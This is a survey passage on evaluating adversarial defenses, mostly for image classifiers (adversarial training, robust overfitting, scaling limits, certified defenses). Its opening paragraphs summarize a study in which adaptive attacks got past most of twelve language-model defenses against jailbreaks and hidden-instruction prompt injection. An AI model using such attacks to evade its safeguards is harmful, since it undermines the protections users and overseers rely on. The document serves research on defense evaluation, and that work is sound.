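Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated twelve defenses for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, chosen to cover a range of techniques. The defenses are meant to stop people from getting a model to break its safety rules, or from hijacking its task with instructions hidden in other text. For most of the defenses, the original papers reported that attacks almost never worked. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

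Nasr and colleagues think language-model defenses are harder to evaluate than image defenses. For images, programs such as PGD use little compute and find adversarial examples far better than a person could. The automated attacks on language models were slow, used a lot of compute and were less reliable, and skilled people still did better. The defenses also had no common evaluation procedure, so nobody could rank them as in the CIFAR-10 table. In their view, adaptive testing of language-model defenses was worse in 2025 than testing in adversarial machine learning had been ten years earlier.

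Privacy research has a related problem. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face-recognition model tries to reconstruct the faces it was trained on. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed the standard attack's loss and made its steps ten times larger. They measured how often a separate classifier recognized the reconstructed face as the right person. On one collection of faces, this success rate rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59.

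The largest increases in attack success rate were among the defenses reported to be the most private. The standard attack had a success rate of 10.5% against NegLS and 15.1% against TL-DMI, so NegLS looked safer. NegLS looked less safe under the adapted attacks, which had success rates of 69.2% against it and 45.9% against TL-DMI.

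## Which robustness gains survived

The most robust CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's study all used adversarial training or a variant of it. The method dates from 2017, and neither the 2018 audit by Athalye and colleagues nor AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by much. Many later papers claimed to improve on it, but some compared a carefully trained new method with a poorly trained old one. A stronger attack can't expose this unfair comparison, because both accuracy figures may be correct.

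### Why adversarial training lost so little

The min-max objective of adversarial training calls for the worst permitted change to each image, but PGD may miss it, so training really works on a lower bound:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{PGD}},y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

The loss that PGD finds can fall because the network has become more robust, in which case the worst-case loss falls too. It can also fall just because the network has become harder for PGD to attack, which widens the gap between the two losses. This second case, called gradient masking, occurred in the unstable TRADES runs. Mądry and colleagues argue that multi-step PGD solves the inner maximization problem well enough to keep the gap small.

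AutoAttack's results on their own network support them. Its three gradient-based attacks left accuracy at 44.28%, 44.75% and 44.75%, and all four attacks together left 44.04%. The attacks use different losses and search methods, so their results would be unlikely to agree this closely if they had missed many adversarial examples. By contrast, the two versions of Auto-PGD left accuracy at 71.40% and 37.54% on Adversarial Interpolation.

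An adversarially trained network also has no filter, detector or random component for an attacker to mishandle. Ordinary PGD already attacks the whole defense, so later attackers could improve only the loss and the search. Those improvements lowered measured robust accuracy by 3.0 points for Mądry and colleagues' network and 3.4 points for TRADES.

Gaining this robustness lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points in the original experiments. It also slows training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that with the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

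### Early stopping and a stronger baseline

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can make a network less robust on new images, although longer ordinary training rarely makes a network worse on them. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured accuracy on new images under ten-step PGD throughout training. Accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and fell to 48.6% by the end, even as the network kept improving on its training images. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. On four image datasets with ℓ∞ limits, it lowered accuracy under attack by between 6.6 and 22.8 percentage points.

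The remedy is early stopping, which means using the network saved when its robust accuracy peaked. This changed the comparison with TRADES, whose published accuracy of 56.6% had looked like a substantial advance. Using the same architecture and 20-step attack as the TRADES paper, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain adversarial training with early stopping. When they trained TRADES to the end instead of stopping it early, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

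Picking the peak by looking at test accuracy would give the baseline an unfair advantage. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop. On a smaller network, this gave 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they chose by test accuracy. They also tried other remedies for overfitting on that network:

| Remedy | Accuracy at the end of training | Best accuracy during training |
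|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout: hide part of each training image | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup: train on blends of images | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Adding the extra images was the only method that clearly beat early stopping alone, and it still had to be combined with early stopping because accuracy varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

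Rice and colleagues conclude that adversarial training with early stopping matches virtually all the recent refinements of adversarial training. Their closest comparison is with TRADES, and all the accuracies they compare were measured under PGD. AutoAttack later lowered the accuracy of one of their models from 58% to 53.42%, about the same as the TRADES model's 53.08% under AutoAttack. But their model is twice as wide as the TRADES network, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

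### Settings that differ between compared papers

Early stopping could not be the whole explanation, because the published TRADES code also stops early. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, therefore compared the training settings of 21 methods. The methods used 30 to 300 passes through the data and batches of 32 to 256 images. Thirteen set weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero, to 0.0001 or 0.0002, and the other eight set it to 0.0005.

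Pang and colleagues then retrained existing methods under matched conditions. These are their results for one architecture, the same one that Mądry and colleagues used, at a limit of 8/255:

| Method | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |
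| TRADES | 0.0002 | 84.50% | 50.94% |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 84.04% | 53.83% |

Changing the weight decay moves the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training by almost 6 points and its clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. A researcher who checked only clean accuracy would not notice a badly trained baseline.

The choice of weight decay can also reverse a comparison. With a weight decay of 0.0005 for TRADES and 0.0002 for the plain method, TRADES appears to gain 5.1 points of robust accuracy. With the values swapped, it appears to lose 1.3 points. With 0.0005 for both, it gains 1.6 points and loses 2.0 points of clean accuracy. TRADES is therefore more robust than the plain method, but by much less than mismatched settings can make it appear.

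Other training settings matter too. On a smaller network, replacing the usual optimizer with Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.5 points. Ending the training attack early on images the network already misclassifies raised clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points. It lowered accuracy by less than 1 point under PGD, but by about 2 points or more under AutoAttack.

The gain from raising the weight decay varies by training method. Pang and colleagues, who tested only CIFAR-10, found that it added just 1.1 to 1.4 points to two forms of adversarial training that need less computation. With the higher weight decay, those methods reached about 44% and 46% under AutoAttack, so saving computation this way lowers robust accuracy by 6 to 8 points.

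In Croce and Hein's table, a model from the Mądry group's public software library scored 49.25%, while the 2017 network scored 44.04% with nearly the same clean accuracy. This is another sign that the baseline was weak. Better training is a likely reason for the difference, but the two models have different architectures, and the appendix does not list the newer model's training settings. The retrained network that scored 52.19% is a better comparison because it has the same architecture as the 2017 network.

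Of the nine CIFAR-10 models that stayed above the original baseline under AutoAttack, only five also exceed the 52.19% baseline. Three used extra data or pre-training, one was the early-stopped model from Rice and colleagues, and the fifth used local linearization and reached 52.84%. Pang and colleagues' plain method did slightly better, reaching 53.01% with slightly softened training labels and a smoother activation function.

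This comparison disadvantages the other methods because only the baseline gets the better settings. Some of them would probably improve with the same settings, as TRADES did. The comparison still shows that a paper's gain over the 2017 network is not evidence that its new idea works.

### How the best accuracy rose from 44% to 74%

The highest AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 rose by about 30 points in seven years. The first large step, a 15.5-point rise to 59.53% in 2019, came from a method that added unlabelled images to the training set. About half of that rise probably came from better training. Plain adversarial training with good settings accounts for about 8 points, and the 2019 model used one of those settings, the better weight decay. The rest is close to the 6.5 points, measured under PGD, that Rice and colleagues gained by adding the same 500,000 images to their own training.

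Researchers then replaced collected images with generated ones. *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website that reproduces part of the RobustBench table, lists a small network trained in 2021 with 100 million synthetic images. It scored 58.50%, about 10 points more than Pang and colleagues got from a similar network without extra data. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list of results, gives 66.1% for a much larger network from the same research. If the two networks were trained similarly, the difference of 7 or 8 points may be due to network size.

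*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) raised the record for robust accuracy to 70.69% by training on images from a better generator. With 20 million generated images, robust overfitting nearly disappeared and the network performed best at the end of training, so early stopping mainly compensates for too little data.

| Year | Model | AutoAttack | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
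| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | Training on PGD examples |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled data | 59.53% | 500,000 more images and better training settings |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 66.1% | Synthetic images and a larger network |
| 2023 | *Better Diffusion Models* | 70.69% | Better synthetic images |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | Modified architecture |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 74% | 300 million synthetic images and more computation |

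The table leaves out some intermediate records. In May 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench's collection had 73.7% robust accuracy, so the record had apparently not improved since 2024.

Later attacks have lowered the leading scores only slightly. Apart from one doubtful result, the attack ensembles that Liu and colleagues built lowered leading models' scores under an ℓ∞ limit by less than half a point. Their tests came before the records of 2023 and 2024, so they support the newest figures only indirectly.

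### The limits of scale

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far larger networks and more data could take the same method. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of image generators. They measured image quality by FID, a score for how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, where 0 means no measured difference. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

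$$L(N,D,q)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+q)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+q)^{\gamma}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $q$ their FID, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. The third term doesn't depend on either, so it is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Better images lower it, but only to $E$, its value at an FID of 0.

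The fit showed that earlier record-holders had used more computation than they needed for their level of robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for classifying each image, then used more computation to reach 74%.

The remaining loss corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% accuracy. Getting near it would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. Their record model used just over $10^{21}$. The prediction extends the fitted curve to nearly a billion times that much computation, and a better training method would change the curve. The prediction is more convincing as evidence that adding computation alone is impractical than as a precise estimate of the ceiling.

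They also showed people images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. One image labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to viewers. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, so people would also score only about 90%. Fort had used a similar argument to defend *Ensemble everything everywhere*, but with only two images.

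If the estimate is right, a perfect score on the benchmark is the wrong goal. Suppose the attack alters 10 of every 100 images so much that their labels are no longer correct, and the best network is marked wrong on all 10. Excluding those images raises the network's accuracy from 74% to 82%, since its 74 correct answers are then out of 90. It still misclassifies 16 images that a person would classify correctly.

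The human estimate and the predicted ceiling are both about 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat each figure as support for the other. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the formula doesn't model human vision. Their proposal to count only attacked images that still fit their labels makes sense even if it is. But it would make evaluation harder, because people would have to judge the images, whereas a program can check an ℓ∞ limit.

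### Certified defenses

A certified defense comes with a proof that no permitted change can alter the model's answer. If $F(x)$ is the answer for image $x$, a certificate with radius $r$ guarantees that

$$\|x'-x\|_p\le r\ \Rightarrow\ F(x')=F(x)$$

The number $p$, usually 2 or ∞, specifies how distance is measured. The guarantee does not depend on the attack used, so a stronger attack can't lower a valid certified accuracy.

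Interval bound propagation is one way to obtain a certificate. If a brightness value of 120 may change by up to 8, the method replaces it with the range from 112 to 128 and calculates the resulting range for every value in the next layer. Repeating this through the network gives a range for each logit. If the lowest possible logit for the predicted class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, no permitted change can alter the prediction. The calculated ranges may be much wider than the real ones, so the method can fail to certify images that are safe. The method also needs special training and a lot of memory, which limits the size of the network.

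Randomized smoothing works with almost any network. It classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and answers with the most common class. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the certified ℓ2 radius is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Here $p_1$ is a cautious low estimate of the winning class's share of the votes, $p_2$ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Because the estimates come from a sample, the certificate holds only with high probability.

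With $\sigma=0.5$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. This is an ℓ2 distance, so it can't be compared directly with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or 0.031. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to about 3/255. Covering 8/255 with the same noise would require the winning class to get about 99.975% of the votes. More noise would increase the radius for a given vote, but it would also hide more of the image.

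Certified defenses have not replaced adversarial training. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged these defenses not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation limits. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe many certificates as too small to rule out adversarial changes that people can't see.

Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that a certificate guarantees users that the model's answer is stable near the image, but not that the answer is correct. A model that answers "dog" to everything would have a certificate for every image. An adversarial example can also have a certificate if it lies far enough inside the region of the wrong class. They conclude that a certificate alone can't show whether someone has tampered with an image, and that certified defenses may offer more "security theater" than security.

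The argument is weaker when the certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's limit. The original image then lies within the certified region around the attacked one, so the model must give both the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the attack did not cause the mistake. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant under a known limit. Their warning applies mainly where the attacker can move an image farther than the certified radius, which is likely when radii are small or nobody knows the limit. The warning doesn't undermine certified accuracy in research papers, where an image counts only if its certified answer matches a known label.

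An attacker can also use changes that the certificate doesn't cover. A small rotation can alter many pixel values and so fall outside the certified distance. An ℓ2 certificate gives much less protection against ℓ∞ changes than its radius suggests. Certificates can also help an attacker who sees them, because they identify regions that the attacker doesn't need to search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

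Cullen and colleagues also answer two objections. One is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but think the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other precautions. The other is that certification is still a tool for specialists, who understand its limits. Cullen and colleagues reply that non-specialists will make decisions based on it too. Both replies depend on how people would behave, and they offer no measurements of that.

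Rounding threatens the proof more directly. A proof normally assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds nearly every result. A program can therefore report a radius slightly larger than the true one, or the deployed network can give a different answer from the network in the proof. Cullen and colleagues mention floating-point attacks, which exploit rounding, among the problems researchers found by studying how mathematical guarantees work in real software. Such an attack can make a certificate false even under its own threat model. Rounding errors are usually tiny, so the resulting examples would tend to lie at the edge of the certified region. Software can reduce the risk by rounding every bound in the safe direction.
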